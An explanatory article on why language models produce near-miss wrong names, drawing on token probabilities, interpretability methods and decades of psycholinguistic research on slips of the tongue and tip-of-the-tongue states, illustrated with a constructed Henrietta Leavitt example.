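# What near-miss errors reveal about how language models recall names

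## What counts as a near-miss name, and why study such errors?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues. They can answer many factual questions from what they learned in training, but they sometimes get people's names wrong. A near-miss name is a wrong name that resembles the right one, in meaning, form or both, more than chance would predict. The right name is called the target. Psychologists have long collected similar mistakes in human speech and used them to work out the steps a speaker takes to find a word. Whether the same method works on language models is an open question. The answer also matters in practice, because the remedy for a wrong name depends on what caused it.

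### A constructed example

In this invented example, someone asks a model who discovered the period-luminosity relation, the rule that certain variable stars take longer to brighten and fade the more luminous they are. The target is Henrietta Leavitt, who found it at the Harvard College Observatory in the early twentieth century. Suppose four attempts produce four wrong answers.

| Answer | What it is | Failure it suggests |
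|---|---|---|
| Annie Jump Cannon | A real astronomer, Leavitt's colleague at Harvard | Choosing the wrong person |
| Henrietta Levitt | The target with one letter missing | Choosing the right person and spelling her name wrongly |
| Henrietta Cannon | Leavitt's first name with Cannon's surname | Mixing two candidates |
| Margaret Ellsworth | A plausible name that belongs to no known astronomer | Having nothing to recall |

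Resemblance in form is easy to measure with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Levitt is one change away from Leavitt, Cannon is six away, and Ellsworth is seven. Unrelated surnames of this length also tend to be about six or seven changes apart, so Cannon counts as a near miss on meaning alone.

Margaret Ellsworth is harder to classify because the surname is arbitrary but the first name suits the time and place. *Margaret Harwood* (Finger, 2025) describes a 1907 graduate who worked at the Harvard Observatory, and *Margaret Walton Mayall* (Notick, 2022) describes another astronomer, who started at Harvard in 1924. The name looks closer to the target than chance when compared with names from the whole world, but not when compared with the names of women who worked at the observatory. An investigator who had Harwood in mind might also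 classify the answer as a blend containing a real colleague's first name, so the label depends partly on which candidates the investigator thinks of.

### Slip or ignorance

The main difficulty is that the same wrong name can come from ignorance or from a slip, which is an error in producing something the speaker knows.

When people get a name wrong, it can also be hard to tell a slip from ignorance. Language Log's *Malaprop(er nouns)?* collects name substitutions by American politicians, including Joe Biden's "Mitterand" for Macron, and quotes David Fay and Anne Cutler, who pointed out in 1977 that using the wrong word need not come from ignorance. A reader's comment under the post adds that calling an error a slip presupposes that the speaker once learned the right name. Biden had surely learned Macron's. But a president who names a former leader of Kazakhstan as the current one may not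 have heard that the leader changed, and the sentence would sound the same either way.

Each answer in the table could come from a model that has learned the correct name or from one that hasn't. A model might have learned only that one of the women at Harvard made the discovery, and Cannon would then be a sensible guess. Levitt might be copied from a misspelling in the training text. A model that associates "Henrietta" with the discovery, but no surname, could well answer Henrietta Cannon. Even Ellsworth might come from a model that has learned the correct name but failed to retrieve it.

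So resemblance to the target cannot by itself rule out a guess. A good guess also resembles the target, because the guesser uses the same clues that identify the target.

### How a model produces a name

A language model produces text in tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Its tokenizer fixes the list of available tokens in advance. Some first names are a single token, while others are split into several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compared 12 tokenizers using 414,493 first names with data from Florida voter registrations. The rate of single-token names ranged from 17.6% for names associated with non-Hispanic Black people to 47.2% for names associated with non-Hispanic White people.

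How a tokenizer splits a name affects which errors are likely. Once a model has chosen a token that covers a whole surname, the spelling is settled. If the tokenizer splits Leavitt into "Le", "av" and "itt", the model can choose the wrong next token after "Le" and write Levitt.

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole name is the product of the steps. If each half of the target has its own token, then

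P(Henrietta Leavitt) = P(Henrietta | question) × P(Leavitt | question, Henrietta).

A program then turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question should always get the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so answers vary. They vary less when a setting called temperature is below 1, which makes the most probable tokens even more likely, and more when it is above 1, which makes the probabilities more equal.

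In an invented example where the right answer is Henrietta Leavitt, the first token is "Annie" with probability 0.40, "Henrietta" with 0.30 and "Leavitt" with 0.25 (the model might give the surname alone), while thousands of other tokens share the rest. Greedy decoding starts with "Annie" and continues to "Cannon" every time, although the two correct openings have 55% of the probability between them. Sampling at temperature 1 would start the right answer in 55% of attempts. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which lowers this to about 49%. Someone who saw only the greedy answer would conclude that the model can't recall Leavitt's name.

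Real models concentrate their uncertainty at the start of an answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, or how widely probability is spread over different tokens, while Llama-3.1 8B answered trivia questions. Entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and then dropped sharply. First-token entropy also separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average over the whole answer did. This is more informative than the drop, which is expected because the start of an answer constrains the rest. It suggests that when the answer is a full name, much of the choice of person happens at the first name.

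It also offers a simple possible explanation for a blend like Henrietta Cannon. The model may have produced the right first name and then, at the next step, a surname that often appears in the same texts, without mixing two people at any one moment.

### Testing for knowledge from the outside

A single answer reveals little about what a model knows, so researchers ask the same question repeatedly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) took one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5 for each question. They recorded ignorance if the right answer never appeared and knowledge if it appeared every time. For the questions in the knowledge group, they then changed the wording around the question and checked whether the model still answered correctly. The three models, all small by present standards, failed on 4% to 24% of these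 questions. One of the errors was a near miss in both meaning and form. Gemma-2-9B correctly named a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, then called it a pentagon when the prompt included a request for factual and precise answers.

The same experiments show why the distinction matters in practice. Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, but never more than 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. The experiments' design partly explains this difference. Altered prompts had caused the first kind of error, so another change of prompt might be expected to undo it, but rewording a prompt cannot supply a name that the model never learned.

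The procedure excludes every question that the model sometimes answers correctly, so it would exclude the invented distribution above. It can also classify weak knowledge as no knowledge, because a name that appears in one sample out of ten will be missing from all five samples 59% of the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) suggests that such rare successes matter. In its experiments, reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, strengthened correct answers that a model already gave occasionally and made recall reliable without adding new facts.

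In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate the two possibilities by changing the context. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model can also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. For example, a model may connect Oasis with the Boardwalk club, where the band played its first gig, when asked about the band but not when asked about the club. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95% to 98% of facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Failure to encode the name is therefore a poor default explanation when a leading model gets a well-documented name wrong, though it may still be a good one for people about whom little has been written.

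*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test closer to the Leavitt question. It had models choose between two scientists and separately asked them about the facts that decided each choice. For the configuration labelled Claude-low, 60.66% of the wrong choices came on questions where the model had answered both separate queries correctly. This is strong evidence that a model can fail to use what it knows, but weaker evidence about naming slips, because the question had already supplied both names.

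Varying wrong answers can be a sign that a model lacks a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked for a date and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. But variation is weak evidence unless we also consider how often a guess would be correct. Correct guesses are rare with dates, but there are few famous women from the Harvard Observatory, so a model with no further information would produce "Leavitt" fairly often.

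### Looking inside the model

Sampling shows what a model can produce, but not how the model arrives at an answer. To find that out, interpretability researchers study what happens inside the neural network between the question and the answer.

The token probabilities come out of a stack of layers. At each position in the text the model keeps a long list of numbers, its activations, and every layer adds something to the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the two parts of a standard layer. Attention moves information between positions, so that the words "period" and "luminosity" can influence what the model computes where the answer has to begin. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the numbers at each position separately, and often does the work of retrieving facts. Leaving out some rescaling, if h stands for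 the activations that enter a layer,

h′ = h + Attention(h), and the layer's output is h′ + MLP(h′).

One way to study a model's activations is to read them with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from them. A probe might find "Leavitt" in the activations while the model answers "Cannon". This alone would not show that the model had recalled the right name and then slipped, because later layers may never use the information a probe finds, as Barez and colleagues stress. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the target. For example, a probe that detects "woman astronomer at Harvard" would appear to have found Leavitt.

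The other thing is to change the numbers and watch the output. In activation patching, the investigator runs the model on two inputs, copies chosen activations from one run into the other, and lets the computation continue. The effect is

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run),

where M is some score of the output, for instance how far the model favours "Henrietta" over "Annie". If activations from a run that ends in Leavitt turn a Cannon answer into a Leavitt answer, then the output depends on something they carry.

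Probing a model's activations and intervening on them can lead to opposite conclusions about which information the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise found that many of the features a probe relies on have little effect on a model's true-or-false answers. Null results from interventions also need careful interpretation, because a model may carry the same information along several routes, and blocking one may leave the answer unchanged.

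### The question in testable form

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts how researchers used regularities in slips of the tongue, such as nouns replacing nouns and consonants replacing consonants, to infer that speakers arrange words and assemble sounds in separate stages. The corresponding question for language models is whether we can infer anything about their internal steps from the proportions of different kinds of near-miss names and the constraints those names obey.

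Matching proportions of each error type would be weak evidence that a model and a person fail in the same way. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compare a deliberately damaged model with people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. They note that a model can reproduce a patient's mix of errors exactly while failing on items unrelated to those the patient gets wrong. In an earlier study from the same group, *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) found that a model's error profile predicted the brain damage of patients with similar errors better than chance in 67% of picture-naming conditions. They say that this does not imply a shared mechanism.

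Yang and colleagues also see the human research as circular, because the error patterns that define the two stages are the main evidence that the stages are separate. Researchers can avoid this circularity with a language model by interfering with its computation directly. If choosing the person and spelling the name are separate steps, disturbing the first should produce more answers like "Annie Jump Cannon" without producing more like "Henrietta Levitt", and disturbing the second should do the reverse.

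## What did slips of the tongue show about how people produce words?

People can't observe how they find a word. They may notice that a word has come to mind, or reject it for a better one, but Levelt (1993) calls introspection largely useless for tracing how it got there. Researchers instead used slips of the tongue to build a theory with two main steps. In lexical selection, the speaker chooses a word for a meaning, and in form encoding, the speaker puts that word's sounds together. For a speaker who knows Leavitt's name, "Cannon" would be an error in lexical selection and "Levitt" an error in form encoding.

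### Types of slip

Two collections of errors did much to establish the field. Fromkin's *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (1971) analysed more than 600 errors that she, her colleagues and her friends had heard or made. Garrett's *The Analysis of Sentence Production* (1975) drew on about 3,400 that he and S. R. Shattuck had gathered, mainly over three and a half years.

Slips differ in the unit that goes wrong and in what happens to it. The unit can be a sound, a whole word or a morpheme, the smallest part of a word that carries meaning, such as "trunk" or the plural "-s". In an anticipation, a unit appears too early, and in a perseveration, an earlier unit comes back. In an exchange, two units trade places, as in Garrett's example "trunked two packs" for "packed two trunks". In a substitution, a unit from outside the intended sentence replaces the right one, and in a blend,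 two candidates merge.

| Process | Unit | Intended | Said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Sound | also share | alsho share |
| Perseveration | Sound | gave the boy | gave the goy |
| Exchange | Sound | keep a tape | teep a cape |
| Exchange | Morpheme | packed two trunks | trunked two packs |
| Exchange | Word | a computer in our own laboratory | a laboratory in our own computer |
| Substitution | Morpheme | grouping | groupment |
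| Substitution by meaning | Word | I really hate to get up | I really like to get up |
| Substitution by form | Word | bottom of page five | bottle of page five |
| Blend | Word | switched or changed | swindged |

Anticipations, perseverations and exchanges involve something the speaker meant to say somewhere in the sentence, so they are most useful for studying how people plan word order. Substitutions and blends are closer parallels to a wrong name because they bring in a competing word that the speaker did not mean to say.

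### How constraints became evidence for stages

Fromkin and Garrett reasoned from the errors speakers do not make. Speakers do not swap consonants with vowels, and they almost never produce a sequence of sounds their language forbids. Garrett also argued that two pieces of a sentence can trade places only if the speaker has both ready at once, and that a mix-up is most likely when the speaker's plan describes the two in similar terms. The kinds of pieces that trade places therefore indicate what the plan contains at that point.

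Word exchanges and sound exchanges followed different constraints. The first two rows below come from Garrett's 1975 collection, and the last comes from his 1980 data, as Bock and Levelt (1994) report them.

| | Word exchanges | Sound exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| The two words belong to the same class, such as noun or verb | 84 of 97 (87%) | 23 of 119 (19%) |
| Two or more words stand between them, out of exchanges with at least one | 48 of 97 (49%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
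| Both come from the same phrase | 19% | 87% |

Word exchanges involved words of the same class more often than sound exchanges did, even at equal distance. When exactly one word stood in between, 37 of 49 word exchanges involved words of the same class, compared with 15 of 56 sound exchanges. Distance could still explain part of the overall difference, because neighbouring words usually belong to different classes.

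Garrett concluded that speakers plan a sentence at two levels. At the functional level, they have chosen words and given them grammatical roles but have not yet put them in order. A noun can then trade places with a distant noun that has a similar role. At the positional level, the words are in order and have sounds attached. Sounds can then move between neighbouring words, whatever their parts of speech.

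"Trunked two packs" supports the second level. The speaker swapped "trunk" and "pack" but left the endings "-ed" and "-s" in place. In 33 of Garrett's 46 exchanges of this type, the only parts left behind were grammatically active endings like these. He inferred that speakers insert words into a frame that already contains the endings.

The adjustments speakers make when they slip give evidence about the order of steps in producing words. One of Fromkin's speakers meant to say "a history of an ideology" and said "an istory of a hideology". The "h" moved to "ideology", and both articles changed to match, so the speaker must have chosen between "a" and "an" after the sounds had moved. Garrett found about 20 errors that required some kind of adjustment, and the speaker had made it in every one.

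Fromkin used such observations to divide speech production into five stages. The speaker forms a meaning, builds a sentence structure for it, assigns the intonation, looks up the words with their sounds, and finally adjusts forms such as "a" and "an". Butterworth (1981), in *Speech errors*, notes that researchers disagreed about the number of levels, their order and what each contained. The errors are much better evidence for a distinction between planning words and planning sounds than for any exact number of stages.

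### Substitutions by meaning and by form

Fromkin thought word substitutions could happen in two ways. She compared the mental dictionary, or lexicon, to a store in which every word has an address, with a separate index of addresses arranged by meaning. A speaker who says "like" for "hate" has taken the wrong address from the index. A speaker who says "present" for "pressure" has the right address but picks up a neighbouring word, because words that begin alike are stored together.

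In *Malapropisms and the Structure of the Mental Lexicon*, Fay and Cutler (1977) studied malapropisms, in which a speaker replaces the intended word with one that sounds similar but is unrelated in meaning, such as "equivocal" for "equivalent". They started with 397 word substitutions from a collection of over 2,000 errors. After removing those in which the two words were related in meaning, and those that could equally well be sound errors or blends, they had 183 malapropisms. They compared these with 79 substitutions in which the two words were related in meaning.

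The malapropism belonged to the same word class as the target in 99% of cases. It had the same number of syllables in 87%, compared with 75% for substitutions by meaning. Where stress could be compared, it fell on the same syllable in 98%, versus 82% for the meaning errors. These meaning errors are a rough chance baseline, so most of the agreement on syllables would occur even if sound played no part in the choice.

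Comparing individual sounds separated malapropisms from substitutions by meaning more clearly. Fay and Cutler located the first point where the error and the target had different sounds, then counted the phonetic features that distinguished those two sounds. For example, "t" and "d" differ in one feature, voicing. The sounds most often differed in one feature for malapropisms and in four for substitutions by meaning. Raymond and Bell, in *Frequency effects in malpropisms*, later confirmed with over 300 examples that malapropisms closely resemble their targets in form.

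Fay and Cutler inferred that people use a single lexicon, arranged by sound, for both speaking and listening. Listeners need that arrangement because they start from the sound and have to compare similar words. Speakers start from a meaning and follow a path of choices to one entry. If they go slightly wrong at the end of the path, they produce a word that sounds like the intended one but is unrelated in meaning.

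Some errors resemble the target in both meaning and sound, such as "rat" for "cat". If speakers chose a word purely by meaning, and its sounds became available only afterwards, "rat" should replace "cat" no more often than a word equally close in meaning, such as "dog", does. Errors like "rat" are found to be more common than this, which is called the mixed-error effect. In *Stages in sentence production*, Dell and Reich tested whether these stages are independent using a collection of errors. They found that wrong words often resembled the target in both meaning and sound, and proposed that information leaks from one stage to the other.

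Fay and Cutler's 183 malapropisms can't confirm or refute this, because they had removed every pair that they judged to be related in meaning.

### Lexical bias

Dell and Reich also found that when speakers misplace sounds, the result tends to be a real word, a tendency known as lexical bias. This is a second problem for the idea that the stages are strictly separate, because a process that only arranges sounds should not be affected by whether they form a word.

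Garrett had seen no such tendency in his collection, where sound errors produced nonwords as often as words. But an even split would show a strong bias if random swaps of sounds produced words only a third of the time.

Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay avoided this difficulty in 1975 by provoking slips in the laboratory. Participants silently read a series of word pairs such as "dog bone", "dust ball" and "dead bug", in which the first word starts with "d" and the second with "b". At a cue, they had to say the next pair aloud quickly. That pair had the opposite order, as in "barn door", and some participants said "darn bore" instead. The experimenters could choose some pairs in which the swap would produce real words and others in which it would not, such as "dart board", which would become "bart doard".

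Swaps that made real words were more frequent than swaps that made nonwords. In a version of the experiment that used nonwords, participants seemed to suppress nonword slips only if real words also appeared among the items. Baars and his colleagues concluded that speakers check what they are about to say and adjust the check to the situation.

### Dell's spreading-activation model

Dell developed the idea of leakage into a computational model, published in 1986. The model is a network with units for features of meaning, words and sounds. Every unit has a level of activation, which passes along connections to other units. Connections run in both directions, so an active word activates its sounds, and active sounds activate all the words that contain them. The flow from sounds back to words is called feedback.

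The version that Dell and colleagues later used for naming pictures, including simulations of aphasia, works as follows:

1. The features of the intended meaning receive activation.
2. Activation spreads through the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. The most active word of the right class wins.
4. That word receives an extra boost, and activation spreads again.
5. The most active sounds win, one for each position in the word.

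At every step each unit changes according to the rule

A_j(t) = (1 − q) × A_j(t − 1) + Σ_i w_ij × A_i(t − 1) + noise.

A_j(t) is the activation of unit j at step t, and q is the share of activation that decays at each step. The sum runs over the units i that connect to j, and w_ij is the strength of each connection. The noise is a small random amount, and the model would never make an error without it.

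A small invented network with four words, "cat", "dog", "rat" and "mat", shows how feedback produces mixed errors. The target, "cat", has ten features of meaning and shares three of them with "dog" and three with "rat". Each of the ten starts with an activation of 10. Half of all activation decays at each step, and every connection has a strength of 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, the words do not send activation back to the features, and noise enters only at the end.

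At step 1 "cat" receives 10 × 10 × 0.1 = 10, while "dog" and "rat" each receive 3 × 10 × 0.1 = 3. At step 2 the words keep these values, because the features restore what the words lose through decay. The sounds also become active at this step. The vowel and the final "t" each reach 1.3, because both "cat" and "rat" contribute to them. The "r" and each sound of "dog" reach only 0.3.

At step 3 these sounds feed back to the words. For "rat" the sum is

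0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × (3 × 2.5) + 0.1 × (0.3 + 1.3 + 1.3) = 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.29 = 2.54.

The first term is what remains after decay, the second comes from the shared features, which have fallen to 2.5 each, and the third is feedback from the sounds.

| Word | Resembles "cat" in | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 3 without feedback | Step 3 with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (target) | 10 | 7.50 | 7.86 |
| rat | Meaning and form | 3 | 2.25 | 2.54 |
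| dog | Meaning | 3 | 2.25 | 2.34 |
| mat | Form | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |

Without feedback, "rat" and "dog" are equally active. With feedback, "rat" is more active than "dog", because "cat" has activated two of the three sounds in "rat". If noise makes the gap between "cat" and each competitor vary with a standard deviation of 2, then without feedback "rat" and "dog" would each overtake "cat" in about 4.3 of every 1,000 attempts. With feedback, "rat" would do so in 3.9 and "dog" in 2.9. Feedback makes both errors rarer, because "cat" gains most from its own sounds, but it leaves the mixed error ("rat") about a third more likely than the error in meaning alone ("dog").

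The same mechanism explains lexical bias. If the sounds of "darn" become active by mistake, they activate the word "darn", which in turn strengthens those sounds. "Doard" has no word unit, so its sounds get no such support.

### The staged model and its monitor

Levelt, Ardi Roelofs and Antje Meyer set out the main alternative in 1999. In their model, activation flows only from meaning to sound. The speaker selects a lemma, an entry that specifies a word's grammar but not its sounds. Only the selected lemma activates a word form. The speaker then retrieves the form's sounds, groups them into syllables and prepares the movements of the mouth.

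This model instead explains mixed errors and lexical bias with a monitor. Speakers check their planned words with the system they use to understand other people, and they can stop an error before saying it. Lexical bias arises because nonwords are easy to notice, so speakers say fewer of them. Speakers make more mixed errors because a word that resembles the target in both meaning and sound is hard to notice.

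A monitor can produce a mixed-error effect without feedback. Suppose a speaker who means "cat" selects "dog" in 10 of 1,000 attempts and "rat" in another 10. If the speaker catches eight of the "dog" errors but only six of the "rat" errors, a listener hears "dog" twice and "rat" four times. The listener could not tell whether the speaker made more mixed errors in the first place, as in Dell's model, or overlooked more of them, as in the staged model.

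Baars and his colleagues' result seems to favour a monitor, because a speaker can relax a check when nonwords are normal, whereas permanent connections between words and sounds should have much the same effect in any context. Corley, Hartsuiker and Martensen, in *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors*, repeated the test with nonword pairs. Swapping the first sounds of "pood gath" gives the words "good path", but swapping those of "pooth gad" does not give two words. Lexical bias again appeared when the silently read pairs included real words and disappeared when they were all nonwords.

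However, the details did not fit a monitor that suppresses nonwords. Such a monitor should reduce nonword slips when real words are present, but instead the number of slips that made words increased. Corley and colleagues suspected that participants had sometimes misread "pood gath" as "good path" and correctly said what they thought they had seen. Early results from a second experiment, in which participants verified the items instead of naming them, suggested that such misreadings were quite possible. If participants did misread the items, part of the laboratory evidence on lexical bias concerns reading, not speech.

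Other evidence is easier to explain with feedback. In *Relative contributions of feedback and editing in language production*, McMillan, Corley and colleagues (2005) provoked slips with word pairs and with tongue-twisters. In both tasks, slips were more likely when they were phonetically similar to what the speaker meant to say.

The two mechanisms are compatible, and speakers do notice and correct some of their errors. The claim that a monitor alone is enough to explain the errors is hard to refute, because a theorist can account for almost any pattern by assuming that speakers catch some kinds of error more often than others. Testing that assumption requires independent evidence about which errors speakers notice.

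### Weaknesses in the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from errors that people happened to hear and write down. Fromkin admitted a "built-in fault" in her method, since many errors occur when nobody can take notes, and listeners miss others. Garrett reported that he rarely noticed vowel errors unless two vowels had swapped places, and that Shattuck differed from him in this. Many of the errors in their collection were made by Garrett himself or by close colleagues.

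Counts of sound errors vary widely, even when they come from recordings. Shallice and Butterworth (1977) estimated 1.6 per 1,000 words of conversation. Garnham and colleagues (1981) found 62 in about 200,000 words, or roughly 0.3 per 1,000.

These biases could exaggerate lexical bias, because a listener may hear a nonword as the nearest real word. They could also hide mixed errors, because a listener may not notice an error that is close to the target in both meaning and sound. Garrett relied on sharp contrasts in how different types of error behaved, such as the 87% and 19% for word class, and mostly avoided comparing how often each type occurred. A listener's biases would have to be very unusual to create a contrast that large. Fromkin also compared her errors with about a hundred that other researchers had taken from tape recordings, and found no sharp differences in kind.

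Some slips are also hard to classify. In "Spanish speaping people", said for "Spanish speaking people", the wrong "p" could be an anticipation of "people" or a perseveration from "Spanish". A speaker who says "tathy" and then corrects it to "Kathy can type" may have anticipated the "t" in "type" or stopped halfway through an exchange. Fay and Cutler cite "pounce" for "bounce", which could be a wrong word or a single wrong sound.

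Fay and Cutler also judged by intuition which words were related in meaning. Among the pairs they counted as unrelated are "happy" for "healthy", "song" for "sound" and "accurate" for "adequate". Another judge might well call these mixed errors. The mixed-error effect is a claim about how many such errors there are, so a few of these judgments can change the result.

Resemblance can also arise by chance. An investigator can estimate how often by pairing each error with a random target from the same list and counting the similar pairs. Suppose 20 of 100 substitutions by meaning share their first sound with the target, but only 8 do after random pairing. This baseline is too low, because words with related meanings sometimes share a part, as "downstairs" and "downtown" do, and random pairing breaks up such pairs. Some of the excess of 12 may therefore not be a mixed-error effect. A fairer baseline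 would use other words of related meaning that the speaker could have said instead.

### Predicting which wrong word appears

Researchers can now use recordings and language models to compare a slip with every other word the speaker might have said. In *Back to the Future*, Upadhye and Futrell (2025) took 773 substitutions from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. In each, the speaker said a wrong word and then corrected it, as in "if people start becoming having chronic illness". They treated the correction, here "having", as the target, and asked what distinguished the error, here "becoming", from the 14,115 other words in the study's vocabulary.

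They trained a small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on transcripts of spontaneous conversation. They used it to measure how well each candidate fitted the words before and after the error, and they did not propose it as a model of the speaker. Their preferred measure of fit with the later words was

log p(word | earlier and later words) − log p(word | earlier words),

which is the information that the later words add once the earlier ones are known. A regression combined these measures with how common each candidate was and how far it was from the target in meaning and in sound.

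Wrong words tended to be common, predictable from what the speaker had just said, and close to the target in meaning and sound. A word that suited the rest of the sentence was less likely to appear as the error. For example, one speaker said "military" before correcting it to "government". Both suited the start of the sentence, but "government" suited the rest better, with a score of 0.86 compared with 0.25. Upadhye and Futrell suggest that speakers make such errors when the words they have just said influence the choice more than the words they are planning. But the later words come from the corrected sentence, which may partly explain why the errors fit them less well.

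The study does not resolve the dispute over mixed errors. The regression weights distance in meaning and distance in sound separately, and does not test whether the two reinforce each other. A mixture of purely meaning-based and purely form-based errors could give both weights the same signs. The study also excludes errors that speakers did not correct. If Levelt and his colleagues are right about the monitor, speakers are most likely to miss mixed errors, so a collection of corrected errors should contain too few of them.

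## Why are people's names especially easy to lose?

Sometimes a speaker can't produce a word they feel sure they know, which psychologists call a tip-of-the-tongue state. In *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, Alan Brown (1991) found that nearly everyone has such experiences, about once a week, and that proper names often trigger them. The missing name is available, meaning that it is stored in the speaker's memory, but not accessible, meaning that the speaker can't produce it on demand. Psychologists disagree about why this happens so often with names, and their explanations lead to different predictions about what a speaker will say instead.

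### Knowing part of a word

Roger Brown and David McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, found a way to produce many tip-of-the-tongue states. They read definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 students. Students who felt that a word was about to come guessed its first letter and number of syllables. They also wrote down any other words that came to mind and sorted them by whether they seemed to resemble the target in sound or in meaning. The experimenter then read out the word, and the students noted whether it was the one they had been looking for.

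The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states, and Brown and McNeill could identify the target word in 233 of them. The students guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time, and its number of syllables just as often. The other words that came to mind also matched the target in form, but mainly when the students had judged them similar in sound.

| Words that came to mind | Same first letter as the target | Same number of syllables |
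|---|---|---|
| 224 judged similar in sound | 49% | 48% |
| 95 judged similar in meaning | 8% | 20% |

For "sampan", students wrote "Saipan" and "sarong", but also "sympoon" and "sanching", which are not words. Matching letters were most common at the start of a word, a little less common at the end and rarest in the middle.

Some students may have accepted the word they heard without having had it in mind. But in 36 cases the student recalled the intended word before the experimenter read it out, and 56% of these students had guessed the first letter correctly.

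Good guessing is harder to rule out. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know ...*, repeated the experiment with a modified procedure and largely confirmed its results, but they found that people also gave correct partial information about words they said they did not know. They may have known more than they realised, or they may have used hints in the definition. For example, someone looking for the name of a Chinese boat could produce "sanching" just by trying to sound Chinese.

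### Evidence that names are harder

Names and ordinary nouns differ in length, frequency and much else, which makes a fair comparison difficult. McWeeny and colleagues solved this in 1987 by using words that can be either a surname or an occupation. Participants saw unfamiliar faces and learned a name and an occupation for each. Half learned that one man was called Mr Baker, and the other half learned that he was a baker. Participants recalled the word better as an occupation. Its sound, length and frequency cannot explain the difference, because the word was the same in both cases.

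Other researchers have replicated this result, and Brédart (2017), in *The cognitive psychology and neuroscience of naming people*, considers it probably the most solid evidence that names are harder to recall. But it concerns newly learned names, and people also fail to recall names they have known for years. A 2006 experiment by James provides better evidence about these familiar names. James chose famous people familiar to both young and older participants. The older group had more tip-of-the-tongue states for the names, but the two groups recalled occupations equally well.

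The names of very familiar people can be an exception. In *Naming very familiar people* (Brédart, Brennen and colleagues, 2005), participants saw the faces of co-workers they met very often, and named them faster than they could categorise them. So the difficulty of recalling a name seems to depend partly on how often a speaker uses it.

### Weak connections or competing names

In 1991, Deborah Burke, Donald MacKay and colleagues proposed the transmission-deficit account, in which weak connections cause tip-of-the-tongue states. In their network, several facts about bakers, such as making bread and selling it, connect directly to the word "baker", and their activation adds up. Facts about an individual connect instead to a unit that stands for that person, and only this unit connects to the name. Connections weaken with age and disuse, and if the one leading to a name becomes too weak, no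 other connection can compensate.

A word that depends on a single connection is easier to lose than a word with several. Suppose each connection has a 10% chance of being too weak, and one working connection is enough to activate a word. A name with one connection would fail once in ten attempts, while a noun with five independent connections would fail once in 100,000. Real connections probably don't fail independently, so the real difference should be much smaller.

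Studies of people with brain damage provide some support for a separate link between a person and a name. Tranel (2006) tested 11 patients with damage at the tip of the left temporal lobe. They named only 58% of the famous people they recognised, compared with 85% for healthy participants and 90% for patients with damage on the right side. This suggests that people can lose names while still knowing who someone is. The result does not explain why healthy people find names hard, since a separate link to names could be just as reliable as the link to other words.

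The transmission-deficit account explains why someone can't recall a name better than it explains why they recall the wrong one. A weak connection to "Leavitt" would leave someone unable to name the astronomer, but it would not by itself make them say "Cannon".

An older explanation, called blocking, is that a wrong name comes to mind first and keeps out the right one. Several experiments that Brédart reviews support this. For example, people take longer to name an actor if they also know the name of a character the actor plays. But in other experiments, seeing a related person's face earlier made wrong answers or tip-of-the-tongue states less frequent.

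Brédart suggests that timing may explain the conflict. A related name seems to interfere when it appears together with the target or immediately before it, and to help when unrelated items come in between. If so, blocking can explain some momentary failures. It is a less convincing explanation when someone can't recall a name all afternoon, unless the competitor keeps coming back. The wrong name may also be a result of the failure rather than its cause, because a speaker who can't retrieve the target will retrieve something close to it instead.

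### Names lack meaning and belong to one person

Another explanation is that names have too little meaning. We can infer that a baker makes bread, but we can infer almost nothing about a man named Baker from his name. If this explanation is right, names that describe their bearers should be easier to recall, and people do fail less often on cartoon characters' names like Grumpy and Snow White than on ones that describe nothing. They also learn a name such as "Lengthy" for a giraffe more easily than "Classy", which describes character instead of appearance. But someone looking at a picture of a giraffe could partly work out "Lengthy" from its neck, so these experiments may be better evidence that an extra clue helps than that a lack of meaning makes names hard to recall.

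Names are also unusual in that each one usually belongs to a single person. In *I recognize your face but I can't remember your name*, Burton and Bruce (1992) built a computer simulation of a network in which names were hard to retrieve even though they weren't stored separately. In such a network, "politician" receives activation from every politician it connects to, while a name receives it from one person.

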